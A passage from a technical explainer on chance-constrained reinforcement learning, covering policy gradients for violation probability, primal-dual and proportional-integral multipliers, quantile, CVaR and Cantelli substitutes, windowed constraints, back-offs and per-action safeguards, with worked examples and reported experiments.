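But a deterministic policy can also choose actions that are certain to break the limit. Suppose the higher first-stage cost varies continuously between 8.5 and 9 instead of always being 9. A deterministic policy can go fast after the low cost, and also whenever the higher cost falls in the top fifth of its distribution. It still has a violation rate of 10% and a reward of 0.6, and every violation again comes from an action that was certain to cause it. An operator who finds that unacceptable needs a smaller α or a separate rule against such actions.

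## Training directly on the probability of violation

A linear program can't find the best policy when the transition probabilities are unknown or when there are too many states for a table, as with a robot that steers by camera. In these cases, engineers use policy gradients. They run the policy, estimate how each parameter affects the outcome, and adjust all the parameters slightly.

Training a policy to reduce its violation rate is harder than training it to reduce its average cost, because a yes-or-no result doesn't split into contributions from individual steps. If a run of 1,000 actions ends over its cost limit, the outcome alone doesn't show which action to change.

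### The gradient of a yes-or-no outcome

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022) published what they believe is the first explicit formula for this gradient in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Earlier methods replaced the constraint with a stricter bound or approximated its gradient.

Let θ stand for the policy's parameters and π(a | s) for its probability of taking action a in state s. The probability of a trajectory is a product:

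P(trajectory) = P(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × …

Let I be 1 if the trajectory stays within the limit and 0 otherwise. The share of compliant trajectories is the sum of I × P(trajectory) over all possible trajectories. Its gradient follows in three steps:

1. For a given trajectory, I doesn't depend on θ, so only P(trajectory) needs differentiating.
2. The gradient of any positive function equals the function times the gradient of its logarithm. This turns the sum back into an average over trajectories, which samples can estimate.
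3. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The starting distribution and the transition rule don't depend on θ, so their terms disappear.

What remains is

∇P(C ≤ d) = E[ I × Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ], summed over the steps of the run.

The formula no longer contains the unknown dynamics. Chen and colleagues give a longer derivation that works through the run one step at a time. Mestres and colleagues obtain the formula as a special case of the likelihood-ratio identity, for which they cite a 1990 paper. Their version holds for any bounded function of the trajectory, so it covers a limit on accumulated cost as well as a safe set.

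A small example shows how weak the signal is. A robot always takes ten steps, even after a violation, and goes fast on each with probability 0.5. Each fast step has a 10% chance of causing a violation, and slow steps are safe. The robot avoids a violation in 0.95¹⁰ = 59.9% of runs. Raising the probability of going fast from 50% to 51% lowers this share by about 0.63 percentage points, so the true gradient with respect to that probability is −0.63.

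Here ∇log π is +2 for a fast step and −2 for a slow one. A compliant run with four fast steps gives an estimate of −4, which has the right sign, but one with seven gives +8, which wrongly implies that going fast improves safety. The estimates are correct only on average. Compliant runs contain 4.74 fast steps on average, instead of 5, and the gradient comes entirely from that difference. It takes about 6,100 runs to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the gradient.

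### Learning from unsafe runs

After an unsafe run, I is 0, so the safety term produces no update. If a new policy is unsafe in 99% of its runs, it learns about safety only from the other 1%. The reward term still updates the policy after an unsafe run, so if that run earned a high reward, its actions can become more likely. Updates from the safe runs correct for this on average, but slowly.

In their later paper, Chen and colleagues fix this with an actor-critic form. They split I at each step into two factors, one for whether the run has been safe so far and one for whether it stays safe from then on. They replace the second factor with the probability of staying safe, given the current state and action. A separate learned function, the critic, estimates that probability. If a run first becomes unsafe at step 7, the actions before the violation now produce updates, with a smaller weight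 on actions that made a violation likely.

Chen and colleagues' variance theorem shows that the sum of the weights on the actions varies less in the actor-critic form than in the other form. It does not establish that the gradient estimate also varies less, because the estimate multiplies each weight by ∇log π, which the theorem leaves out. They acknowledge this and call the claim of a less variable gradient "merely an intuition". The theorem also assumes that the critic's probabilities are exact.

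The intuition is sound for a single step, because replacing an outcome with its conditional average cannot increase the variance of that step's term. But the variance of the total also depends on correlations between different steps' terms, which could offset any reduction.

Another remedy is to subtract a baseline from the outcome, as the formula of Mestres and colleagues does. The baseline is a number that doesn't depend on the action taken. Subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged because ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's own actions. With a baseline of 0.6 in the ten-step example, a compliant run has a weight of 0.4 and an unsafe run a weight of −0.6, so both produce updates.

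| Weight on each action in the ten-step example | Variance of one run's estimate | Runs for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome of the whole run** | 24.1 | 6,100 |
| **Actor-critic, exact critic** | 18.7 | 4,700 |
| **Outcome of the whole run, with baseline** | 9.1 | 2,300 |
| **Actor-critic, exact critic, with baseline** | 0.07 | 17 |

The actor-critic form alone reduces the variance by only about a fifth here. Combined with a baseline that is also exact at each step, it reduces the number of runs needed from thousands to 17. A real critic is never exact, and its errors bias the gradient, particularly early in training, when it has been trained on little data.

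The critic that Chen and colleagues used for navigation estimated the chance of staying safe from the distance to the nearest obstacle, using an S-shaped curve with two learned parameters. The estimate did not depend on how many steps remained. Such a critic must use the distance after the action, because the distance before it is the same whichever action the agent takes. A weight based on the earlier distance would act like a baseline and contribute nothing to the average gradient.

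### The primal-dual loop

A gradient for the violation rate is only half of a training method. The algorithm also has to decide how much safety is worth relative to reward. Chen and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier λ and the combined objective

expected reward + λ × (share of compliant runs − (1 − α)).

Each round of their loop has three steps:

1. Run the current policy once.
2. Estimate the gradient of the combined objective from that run, and move the policy's parameters along it.
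3. Raise λ by η(1 − α) if the run was unsafe, or lower it by ηα if the run was compliant, but never below zero. Here η is a small step size.

In the navigation experiment, α = 0.05 and η = 0.002, so an unsafe run adds 0.0019 to λ and a safe run subtracts 0.0001. These changes cancel out on average when one run in twenty is unsafe.

This makes λ a running tally of excess violations. If it starts at zero and equals λₙ after n runs, then

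share of unsafe runs during training ≤ α + λₙ / (ηn).

For example, if λ is 20 after 250,000 runs, the excess is at most 20 / (0.002 × 250,000) = 4 percentage points, so at most 9% of the training runs, or 22,500, were unsafe. As long as λ stays bounded, the excess shrinks towards zero as training continues. This is the main idea behind the proof that the loop meets the constraint on average.

The guarantee covers the average over all the policies that training produced. It would hold even if the violation rate kept swinging between 2% and 8% forever, and the last policy could be one of those at 8%. To make the average apply in deployment, an operator can save all the policies and draw one at random before each run. An operator who deploys only the last policy has to test it on fresh runs.

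The proof that λ stays bounded assumes that some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin and that every policy update brings the combined objective to within a fixed error of its maximum. The second assumption is unrealistic for a neural network, and in the experiments the policy takes a single gradient step per round. The guarantee that the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most η(1 − α)²/2 plus that error relies on the same assumption. With the navigation settings, the first term is only 0.0009, but the error is unknown.

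The problem also has a duality gap because the set of compliant policies is not convex. Alternating between several policies may earn more reward than any single compliant policy while keeping the average violation rate within α. Chen and colleagues show that this gap is at most λαT/(T + 1), where λ comes from the average-form problem. The same expression bounds the reward lost by using the average form.

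In the navigation experiment, they trained a policy with 441 radial basis functions for 250,000 episodes, five times with each gradient estimate. The share of safe episodes approached 95% with both estimates, but the actor-critic form got there faster and varied less between training runs. Their plots show averages over time, which match the theorem but smooth out any swings from one policy to the next.

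The average multiplier levelled off at about 20 with the whole-run estimate and about 10 with the actor-critic form. The best multiplier depends on the problem, not on how the algorithm estimates the gradient, so the difference suggests that at least one version had settled away from the optimum, or that the averages still reflected early training.

Tests of the final policies are a more direct check. In the lunar landing task described earlier, the actor-critic version met the 95% requirement, while the version using the whole-run estimate fell short at 93.3%. This result doesn't contradict the theory, which does not guarantee how final policies will perform.

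On the PointGoal1 navigation benchmark, the actor-critic method had a safety score of 94.30%, compared with 89.39% for the average form and 80.59% with no constraint. Its return was 6.76, compared with 5.63 for the average form and 14.79 with no constraint. The safety score is hard to interpret as a share of safe runs, because ten policies with five evaluations each would give 50 runs, and 94.30% of 50 is not a whole number. Either each evaluation covered several episodes or the score is a share of something else, such as time steps.

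### Multipliers that oscillate

The multiplier λ is a running total of how far the violation rate has been above or below its limit α, so it responds late. It keeps rising as long as the rate is above α and is already too high by the time the policy complies. The policy then becomes overcautious until λ has fallen, and by then λ is too low.

A simplified model shows the cycle. Suppose α is 5% and a multiplier of 10 exactly balances the reward from taking risks. At each update, the violation rate falls by one percentage point for each unit the multiplier is above 10, or rises by one for each unit it is below. The multiplier then rises by one for each percentage point the new violation rate is above 5%, or falls by one for each point it is below. Training starts with a violation rate of 8% and a multiplier of 10.

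| Update | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Violation rate, multiplier only** | 8% | 8% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 5% | 8% | 8% | 5% |
| **Violation rate, with proportional term** | 8% | 6.5% | 4.3% | 3.9% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 5.3% | 4.9% | 4.8% |

With the multiplier alone, the cycle repeats every six updates indefinitely. The average violation rate is exactly 5%, but a third of the policies have a rate of 8%.

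The second row adds a term that responds immediately, so the weight on violations is the multiplier plus half the current excess in percentage points. The swings shrink by about 30% per update, and from the ninth update on, the violation rate stays within 0.1 points of 5%.

With the immediate term alone, the weight would be half the current excess. It would reach the necessary 10 only when the excess was 20 points, so the violation rate would settle at 25%. The multiplier removes this permanent error because it keeps changing until the excess is zero.

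Control engineers call this combination proportional-integral control. Peng, Mu and colleagues (2021) applied it to chance constraints in *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning* and tested it on a simulated car-following task. They also limit the accumulation while the violation is large, so the multiplier doesn't build up and overshoot.

In real training, the algorithm has only a noisy estimate of the violation rate. At a true rate of 5%, an estimate from 100 runs has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The proportional term in the example would turn this error into random changes of about 1.1 in a weight of 10. A larger proportional term damps the cycle more strongly, up to a point, but it also adds more noise to the weight.

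### Constraining a quantile instead

Suppose every run of an early policy has a cost of about 80 and the limit is 25. An update that lowers the cost to 60 is progress, but the violation rate is still 100%. The 95% quantile of cost reflects the improvement, falling from about 80 to 60.

In quantile-constrained policy optimisation, Jung and colleagues require the (1 − α)-quantile of the trajectory cost to be at most d. This is equivalent to the chance constraint, because the quantile is at most d exactly when the violation rate is at most α. The Lagrange multiplier now applies to the gap between the quantile and d, which is measured in units of cost.

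The equivalence is less useful for yes-or-no harms such as collisions. The quantile is then 0 if the violation rate is at most α and 1 otherwise, so it doesn't show gradual progress. The theory assumes that the cost distribution is smooth and strictly increasing, an assumption that suits accumulated costs such as energy use.

Policy gradients need another step, because a quantile is not an average of summed costs. Jung and colleagues look for an extra cost at each step that would make it one:

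quantile = E[ sum of (actual cost + added cost) ].

The added costs generally depend on the policy. Policy A from earlier, with a cost of 10 in 90% of runs and 60 in the rest, has an average of 15 and a 95% quantile of 60, so its added costs must total 45. Policy B costs 20 in every run, so its added costs total zero. If the added costs didn't depend on the policy, an ordinary algorithm for average costs could control the quantile.

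Jung and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, suitable added costs exist for a given policy. They also prove that the added costs of one policy are approximately right for another if the two choose actions with similar probabilities in every state. The algorithm can therefore hold the added costs fixed during each update if the update is small.

A related problem is that quantiles cannot be estimated from individual steps in the same way as expected costs. The expected cost from the current state equals the cost of this step plus the discounted expected cost from the next state, averaged over the possible outcomes, but quantiles do not obey this rule. Jung and colleagues show that a version of it holds approximately for quantiles if each possible next state is weighted by how likely a run through it is to end with a total cost right at the quantile. The error is at most εR/(1 −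 ε), where R bounds the change in the quantile from one step to the next and ε measures how far the cost distribution departs from a straight line over that range. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, the error is at most about 1.1 units of cost.

The weights and the quantile both depend on the tail of the cost distribution, where samples are scarce. Jung and colleagues therefore fit a Weibull curve:

P(C > x) = exp(−(x/b)ᵏ).

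A neural network learns the scale b and the shape k for each state. The quantile is b × (ln(1/α))^(1/k). With b = 10 and α = 0.05, the quantile is 17.3 for k = 2, 30.0 for k = 1 and 89.7 for k = 0.5, so the model can represent both thin and very heavy tails.

They object to WCSAC, an earlier method that assumes a normal distribution, because the tail of a normal curve always falls off in the same way. Suppose costs follow a Weibull curve with b = 10 and k = 1, which has a mean and standard deviation of 10. A normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation puts the 95% quantile at 26.4 instead of 30.0, a modest error, but it puts the 99.9% quantile at 40.9 instead of 69.1. A designer who relied on the normal curve would expect a cost above 40.9 in 0.1% of runs, but it would occur in 1.7%.

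The Weibull form is also an assumption. Jung and colleagues motivate it with large deviations theory, which describes how quickly the probability of extreme outcomes falls in certain random processes. They say the exact rate for a trajectory's cost is hard to derive, so they approximate it directly. The fitted curve can miss the true tail if that tail has a different shape, for instance because one rare fault adds a huge cost.

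The algorithm reportedly met the required violation rate after training. The constraint applies to discounted cost, so a designer whose limit applies to the undiscounted sum of costs would have to measure the violation rate again using that sum.

### Limiting each update

Robust safe gradient flow, which Mestres and colleagues develop for trajectory-level constraints, does without a running multiplier. At each update it looks for the step closest to the one that reward alone would suggest, among the steps that satisfy a safety condition. Let g be the violation rate minus α, so that g is positive when the policy breaks the constraint. A step ξ in the policy's parameters must satisfy

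r × g + ∇g · ξ + (b/2) × ‖ξ‖² ≤ 0,

where r and b are positive settings. The parameters then change by h × ξ, where h is the step size.

If the policy complies, g is negative and the condition lets the violation rate rise a little, by less as it approaches α; otherwise the rate has to fall. The last term penalises large steps because the gradient predicts their effects less accurately. With α = 5% and the settings from the drone experiment, r = 0.1 and h = 0.15, a policy with a violation rate of 2% may add at most 0.1 × 0.15 × 3 = 0.045 percentage points in one update, and a policy at 8% must lose at least that much, as predicted by the gradient.

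The permitted steps form a ball, so the algorithm can find the closest one with a simple formula. If no step is permitted, the algorithm moves in the direction that reduces g fastest. With exact gradients and small enough steps, a policy that initially satisfies the constraint still satisfies it after every update.

With estimated gradients, the guarantee acquires a margin m. With high probability, after t updates,

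g after t updates ≤ (1 − rh)ᵗ × (initial g) + (1 − (1 − rh)ᵗ) × m.

An unsafe starting policy therefore approaches the limit at a rate set by rh. If the estimates are unbiased and their sampling error is at most ε, the margin m is ε + ε²/(2r(b − Lh)), where L bounds how quickly the gradient of g changes. To make the true constraint hold, a designer can tighten α by m.

Mestres and colleagues implement the method as a filter on PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. They first compute the PPO update. If it satisfies the safety condition, they apply it unchanged. Otherwise, they replace it with the closest permitted step. If the replacement would change the policy's behaviour too much, they halve it, up to four times.

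A humanoid robot was trained in simulation to walk, squat and crawl. While walking, it had to keep its base at least 0.67 metres high, limit its tilt and keep its centre of pressure between its feet. It had to keep its base above 0.4 metres while squatting, and its base and head below 0.2 metres while crawling. A separate policy flew a small drone between changing targets while obstacles moved around it, some towards it.

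Over five random seeds, the method produced far fewer episodes with a violation than plain PPO in walking and eventually earned a similar reward. In squatting, it was safer than both CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO, and it performed the task better than CPO and about as well as the Lagrangian version. Plain PPO with a fixed safety penalty did about as well as the method, but only with a suitable penalty weight, which depended heavily on the task. The method's advantage over a fixed penalty is therefore mainly that it takes less trial and error to tune.

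The drone policy kept its violation rate low throughout training, with a return similar to plain PPO's. PPO already had penalties for approaching obstacles in this experiment, and larger penalties made its training unstable. The real humanoid and drone ran their policies without further training, and the drone avoided approaching obstacles. These demonstrations show that the policies can work outside simulation but do not establish a violation rate.

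The experiments used the limit on average cost described earlier for training, so they provide evidence for the update rule but not for training directly on the violation rate.

### How many rollouts the guarantee needs

The guarantee also requires a minimum number of complete runs, or rollouts, for every update. Suppose the sampling error must be at most ε, except with probability f. If each run's estimate of the constraint value lies between −1 and 1, as does each component of its gradient estimate, the requirements are

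- for the constraint value: 2 ln(4/f) / ε² rollouts
- for the gradient of a policy with n parameters: 2n ln(4n/f) / ε² rollouts.

With ε = 0.05 and f = 0.001, estimating the constraint value takes about 6,600 rollouts, which is easy in a fast simulator. Estimating the gradient of a policy with 100,000 parameters takes about 1.6 billion. A policy of that size is realistic, since the squatting policy has over 160,000 weights between its hidden layers alone. Its entire training used about 590 million time steps, equivalent to 1.2 million full episodes. A single update that met the requirement would take over 1,300 times as much experience.

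Estimating the gradient takes so many runs because the bound limits its total error across all parameters. To keep the total below 0.05, each of 100,000 components needs an error below about 0.00016. The bound also uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose here because real gradients usually vary much less than their full range. The requirement therefore reflects the method of proof more than the number of runs the algorithm needs to work.

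More rollouts would not be enough with the humanoid settings, where r = 0.00002 and h = 0.5. These values guarantee only about a 6% reduction in an unsafe policy's excess over the roughly 6,000 updates of the squatting task. If a designer used the same r for a chance constraint, with b = 1 and ε = 0.05, the margin m would exceed 60, which guarantees nothing because a violation rate cannot exceed 1. The drone settings are more useful in theory because they halve the excess every 46 updates and, if Lh is small and the estimates are unbiased, give a margin of about 0.06.

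Mestres and colleagues say that their experiments do not meet some of the theory's assumptions, including the rollout requirement and the condition on step size. They also have no tight bounds on the bias in their estimates, which comes from learned critics, repeated PPO steps on the same data and a common shortcut in discounting. The crawling task departs further from the theory because its height limit tightened during training.

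The length of the simulated runs is another source of bias. Each squatting update used 4,096 parallel simulations of 24 steps (about half a second), while an episode lasts ten seconds. The constraint estimate sums costs only within these short segments. That is enough to estimate how often the robot is in an unsafe state, which is what an average limit needs, but not what share of ten-second episodes contain a violation.

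## Training on a substitute that is easier to optimise

When α is small, violations are rare, so a batch of training runs contains little information about which actions cause them. Many algorithms therefore constrain another quantity that is easier to estimate. Markov's inequality and the union bound give constraints of this kind on the average, but these are very strict. The substitutes in this section use more information about the costs.

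A simple family of policies helps compare some of these substitutes. Under each policy, a share p of runs have a cost of 60 and the rest have a cost of 10. With d = 25 and α = 0.05, the chance constraint allows p up to 5%. Markov's condition rejects the whole family, because it requires an average cost of at most 1.25 and the average here is always at least 10.

### The average of the worst runs

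The CVaR constraint requires the worst fraction α of runs to have an average cost of at most d. It implies the chance constraint. Suppose α is 5% and d is 25. If more than 5% of runs have a cost above 25, then the worst 5% all do, so their average is also above 25 and the CVaR constraint is violated.

A policy that satisfies the chance constraint can still violate the CVaR constraint. With p = 4%, the worst 5% of runs consist of the 4% that cost 60 and another 1% that cost 10. Their average cost is (4 × 60 + 1 × 10) / 5 = 50, twice the limit. In this family, CVaR equals 10 + 1,000p as long as p is at most 5%, so the CVaR constraint requires p to be at most 1.5%. If the high-cost runs cost 110 instead of 60, p must be at most 0.75%.

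This strictness is useful if a cost of 110 is more harmful than a cost of 60. If every cost above 25 leads to the same flat battery, the strictness reduces reward without any benefit.

For yes-or-no harms such as collisions, CVaR is p/α when p is at most α, so setting d = 0 forbids all violations. Setting d = 0.99 describes the same event and, with α = 5%, allows p up to 4.95%. But this only rescales the violation rate and leaves the training signal just as sparse.

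Algorithms usually compute CVaR from a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev:

CVaR = the minimum over η of η + E[max(C − η, 0)] / α.

The (1 − α)-quantile of cost is a value of η that achieves the minimum. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) built a training method on this formula in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*. The trajectory-based version repeats four steps:

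1. Run the policy for a batch of complete trajectories.
2. Raise η if more than a share α of the costs exceed it, and lower it otherwise.
3. Change the policy to earn more reward and to reduce the excess C − η in the runs that cost more than η. The excess has a weight of λ/α.
4. Raise the multiplier λ if the estimated CVaR is above d, and lower it otherwise.

The step sizes make η change fastest and λ slowest, so η can keep up with the changing policy. With α = 0.05, only about five runs in a batch of 100 affect the safety part of the update, and each one's contribution is multiplied by 20, which makes the update noisy. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, also object that the method offers no safety guarantee during training.

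### Assuming a bell curve

WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic), by Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), learns the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost and assumes that the cost is normally distributed. CVaR is then μ + kσ, where k depends only on α and is 2.06 for α = 0.05. Every run helps to estimate μ and σ, so the method doesn't rely on a handful of runs. It can also reuse data from earlier policies.

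This estimate can be too low if the distribution isn't normal. Suppose a policy has zero cost in 94% of runs and a cost of 40 in the other 6%. Its mean is 2.4 and its standard deviation is 9.5, so the formula gives a CVaR of 22, within the limit of 25. The true CVaR is 40, and the violation rate of 6% exceeds the allowed 5%. A policy can therefore satisfy the normal version of the CVaR constraint and still violate the chance constraint.

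Tangri and Calliess measured how large the error can be in trained agents. On a walking task, the mean cost was typically 6.1 standard deviations below the limit. A normal distribution with that mean and spread would exceed the limit about once in a billion runs, but the agents exceeded it in 0.2% of runs. On a navigation task, the gap was 5.0 standard deviations, and the normal prediction was about 30,000 times too low. They did not test WCSAC itself, so these figures do not measure its performance.

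### Mean and spread without the bell curve

Cantelli's inequality, also known as the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, uses the same two numbers but holds for every distribution with a finite variance. If the mean is below the limit,

P(C > d) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (d − μ)²).

The right-hand side is at most α when

μ + σ√(1/α − 1) ≤ d.

The mean must be at least 4.4 standard deviations below the limit when α = 0.05, 7 when α = 0.02, and almost 32 when α = 0.001.

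Suppose the mean cost is 12, the standard deviation is 4 and the limit is 25. The bound on the violation rate is 16 / (16 + 169) = 8.6%, so the policy fails at α = 0.05. If its costs are normally distributed, its true violation rate is only 0.06%.

For policies whose cost is either 10 or 60, the Cantelli constraint allows p up to about 0.46%, less than a third of what the CVaR constraint allows. Tangri and Calliess explain that the Cantelli constraint is never looser than the CVaR constraint, because it accounts for the worst distribution with the given mean and variance. A policy that satisfies it therefore also satisfies the CVaR constraint, and hence the chance constraint.

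The Cantelli constraint is easier to estimate than CVaR when α is small. For a batch of N runs, Tangri and Calliess show that the relative variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/(αN) for CVaR and to 1/(fN) for the Cantelli constraint, where f is the share of runs with any cost at all. If every run has some cost and α = 0.02, the relative variance is about 50 times larger for CVaR, ignoring constants. The result assumes that costs don't vary too widely relative to their average, so a very heavy tail weakens it. In the family of policies above, all the variation comes from the high-cost runs, which makes σ as hard to estimate as p.

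Their algorithm, Canary, needs the average of C² as well as the average of C. It computes C² as a sum over steps by assigning each step the value c² + 2yc, where c is the step's cost and y is the total cost of the earlier steps. For example, two steps that cost 3 and 4 get values of 9 and 16 + 24, which add up to 49, or 7². The agent has to observe y, just as it had to observe the remaining budget. Like CPO, Canary then makes small policy updates that should keep both the mean and the Cantelli expression within bounds. If no small update can do this, it stops optimising reward and reduces whichever is out of bounds, starting with the mean.

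Tangri and Calliess compared the methods at α = 0.02 on three simulated tasks: a walking robot with a battery budget, navigation around hazards and a small frozen lake with icy tiles. The table gives the average violation rate and reward over the second half of training, for 30 training runs per method.

| Constraint in training | Walking | Navigation | Frozen lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cantelli** | 0.2%, reward 81 | 1.1%, reward 4.0 | 1.6%, reward 0.67 |
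| **CVaR** | 3.8%, reward 123 | 1.5%, reward 6.4 | 2.0%, reward 0.93 |
| **Violation rate itself** | 3.0%, reward 203 | 6.0%, reward 12.1 | 4.1%, reward 0.96 |
| **None** | 69.4%, reward 1,321 | 51.2%, reward 69.0 | 30.8%, reward 1.00 |

Canary was the only method whose average violation rate was below 2% on all three tasks. It was within the limit in every training run on the walking task and in 87% of runs on the other two. The loss of reward is clearest on the frozen lake, where the CVaR method was right at the limit and earned 0.93 compared with Canary's 0.67. In navigation, the reward difference between the two methods is too uncertain to interpret.

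On the walking task, the CVaR method's violation rate was almost twice the allowed rate, even though any policy that satisfies the CVaR constraint also satisfies the chance constraint. Errors in estimation or training can leave the policy's true CVaR above its limit, and the chance constraint is then no longer guaranteed.

On the walking and navigation tasks, Canary did not meet its own constraint either. The Cantelli expression averaged above its bound in every training run. The typical gaps of 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations correspond to Cantelli bounds of 2.6% and 3.8%, both above 2%. The actual violation rates were acceptable because the inequality is loose. This looseness provides a useful safety margin, but its size depends on the task.

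### Counting windows of several steps

For a safe-set constraint, the union bound counts unsafe steps, while the direct method uses one result for the whole run. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a constraint between the two. They divide the run into overlapping windows of N + 1 consecutive states and require

E[number of completely safe windows] ≥ T + 1 − N − α.

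A run has T + 1 − N windows, so the constraint keeps the expected number of windows containing an unsafe state to at most α. Every run with a violation has at least one such window, so the constraint implies the chance constraint for any N. It is the union-bound condition when N = 0 and the chance constraint itself when N = T, because there is then only one window.

Chen and Paternain expect a larger N to reduce the bias of the cumulative form, meaning the reward it loses by being too strict, while increasing the variance of the gradient. But an intermediate N can be stricter than both extremes. Suppose a policy enters an unsafe state for one step in the middle of 4% of its runs. With N = 0 or N = T, the expected number of unsafe windows per run is 0.04, which is acceptable at α = 0.05. With N = 5, the unsafe step falls in six windows, so the expected number is 0.24 and the policy violates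 the constraint.

Their algorithm avoids this problem because it doesn't enforce the theorem's threshold. At each step, it adds the multiplier λ to the reward if the last N + 1 states were all safe. For one unsafe step in mid-run, the agent therefore loses N + 1 bonuses, rather than one bonus or the bonus for the entire run. The algorithm then adjusts λ according to whether the whole run was safe, aiming for the share of safe runs that the actual chance constraint requires, 1 − α.

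They tested N = 5 on six simulated tasks, with 200-step runs and a target of 95% safe runs. The table shows the return and the share of safe runs near the end of training.

| Task | N = 0 | N = 5 | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ball, run** | 374, 60% | 380, 87% | 3, 61% |
| **Ball, circle** | 103, 63% | 143, 84% | 18, 81% |
| **Ball, reach** | 0.93, 66% | 1.48, 80% | −0.66, 76% |
| **Car, run** | 241, 56% | 230, 88% | 71, 87% |
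| **Car, circle** | 55, 75% | 64, 82% | 27, 96% |
| **Car, reach** | 1.18, 89% | 1.69, 88% | 0.01, 97% |

Using N = 5 improved both return and safety over N = 0 on four tasks. On the other two, it improved one measure and slightly worsened the other. Training on the whole-run result produced low returns on all six tasks, and on the first task it achieved neither safety nor reward, which fits the claim that the gradient from the whole-run result is too noisy.

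However, no policy trained with N = 5 reached the 95% target. The multiplier tends to rise while the safe share is below 95%, so longer training would probably have made these policies safer and reduced their returns. The experiments show that windows speed up learning, but not how much reward remains once the constraint holds.

### Tightening the limit

A designer can also keep ordinary limits on the state at each step and make them stricter than required. Process engineers call the difference a back-off. If a reactor's nitrate concentration may not exceed 800 and the back-off is 50, the designer trains the policy to keep it below 750.

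A back-off guarantees nothing by itself, so its size has to come from tests. Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty*, tune it with simulated runs:

1. Train a policy with no back-offs, using a penalty for breaking the limits.
2. Simulate 500 runs. For each limit and time step, set the initial back-off to the distance between the average of the constrained quantity and a high quantile of it.
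3. Multiply all the back-offs by a common factor and retrain, starting from the previous policy.
4. Simulate 500 new runs and compute the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the share of runs that stay within every original limit throughout.
5. Increase the factor if the bound is below 1 − α and decrease it if the bound is above. Halve the search interval each time and return to step 3.

The common factor reduces the search to one number, however many limits and time steps there are.

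The test case was a simulated reactor in which cyanobacteria make phycocyanin, a natural colouring. The policy controls the light and the nitrate supply, and must keep both the nitrate concentration and the ratio of product to biomass within limits in 99% of runs, with 99% confidence. Without back-offs, the policy broke both limits and reached a final product concentration of 0.172. With them, it stayed within the limits and reached 0.159, which is 7.6% lower.

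With 500 runs, the lower bound is 99.1% if there are no violations and 98.7% if there is one. The bound can't be exactly 99%, so the search in effect looks for the smallest back-offs that produce 500 runs without a violation. The final policy also needs a separate test, because each retrained policy gets another chance to pass by luck. A policy with a violation rate just over 1% has about a 0.7% chance of passing, but if the search tries ten such policies, there is a 6% chance that at least one passes.

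*Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Chaudhary, Armellin and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated runs during training. It leaves the limit unchanged and penalises the policy if the 95% quantile of a simulated sample exceeds that limit. Like quantile-constrained policy optimisation, this method measures progress in the units of the constraint.

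The main test is a flight from Earth to Mars with an uncertain starting position and velocity. A conventional optimiser first plans a route that ignores the uncertainty. The policy then learns adjustments to each planned engine burn and rules for correcting deviations from the route. Each training episode simulates 512 spacecraft under the same policy outputs, and up to 25 of them can exceed a limit without a penalty. An episode therefore produces an estimate of the quantile instead of a single yes-or-no result. The estimate is still uncertain, since 25 violations in 512 independent runs are consistent with a violation rate of almost 7%.

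In 100,000 test flights, every spacecraft arrived within Mars's sphere of influence, the region where the planet's gravity dominates. The 95% quantile of fuel use, measured as total change in velocity, was 12.66 km/s. This was 5.5% lower than with an established robust optimisation method, and 26% higher than the fuel use of the planned route without uncertainty. The tests included random disturbances that were absent from training.

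The fuel saving may partly reflect a less precise arrival. The average arrival point was about 108,000 km off target in one direction, compared with about 400 km for the established method. That error was acceptable under the capture constraint, but it makes the comparison less equal. The limit on engine burns also applies to each of 21 burns separately, so if 5% of flights could exceed it at each burn, a large majority could exceed it at least once. Chaudhary and colleagues report that the 95% quantile of each burn stayed below the limit, but this doesn't show how many flights ever exceeded it. A designer who needs a limit on the whole trajectory should constrain the quantile, across flights, of the largest burn in each flight.

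### Constraining each step's effect on safety

All these methods change the policy through training. A safeguard can also correct individual actions before the agent takes them, which matters when a violation during training would damage a real robot. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) does this by limiting how much each action may reduce the probability of staying safe.

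Let Ψ(s) be the probability that the agent stays safe from state s onwards. The constraint on an action is

E[Ψ(next state)] − Ψ(s) ≥ −F(Ψ(s) − (1 − α)),

where F is a concave function with F(x) ≤ x. With F(x) = x and α = 0.05, an agent in a state with Ψ = 0.99 may take an action that lowers the expected probability by up to 0.04. If Ψ is 0.90, the action must raise it by at least 0.05. The agent can therefore take risks when it is safe but has to recover when it isn't.

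A neural network estimates the effect of each action on safety. If the policy proposes an action that fails the condition, an optimiser adjusts the action until the estimate passes. This took an average of 1.9 adjustments per action on one real robot and 6.8 on another.

The proof shows that the expected safety probability after each step is at least 1 − α. This bound implies the chance constraint for the whole run only if Ψ describes the agent's actual behaviour, including the corrections and any later risks. If the network is trained as though the agent will act perfectly safely after the current step, an action with an immediate 5% risk can pass at every step, and after ten such actions the agent has a 40% chance of at least one violation. The proof also equates the violation probability with a discounted value, which gives late violations less weight.

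The experiments used α = 0.2. In a simulated reaching task, the method had the highest return of the seven methods tested and the lowest cost rate, at 0.003 compared with 0.05 for the next safest. In a simulated task where a robot picked fruit near a moving obstacle, the method was again the safest, but its return of −306 was lower than the −171 of an earlier correction method, which had a cost rate of 0.08.

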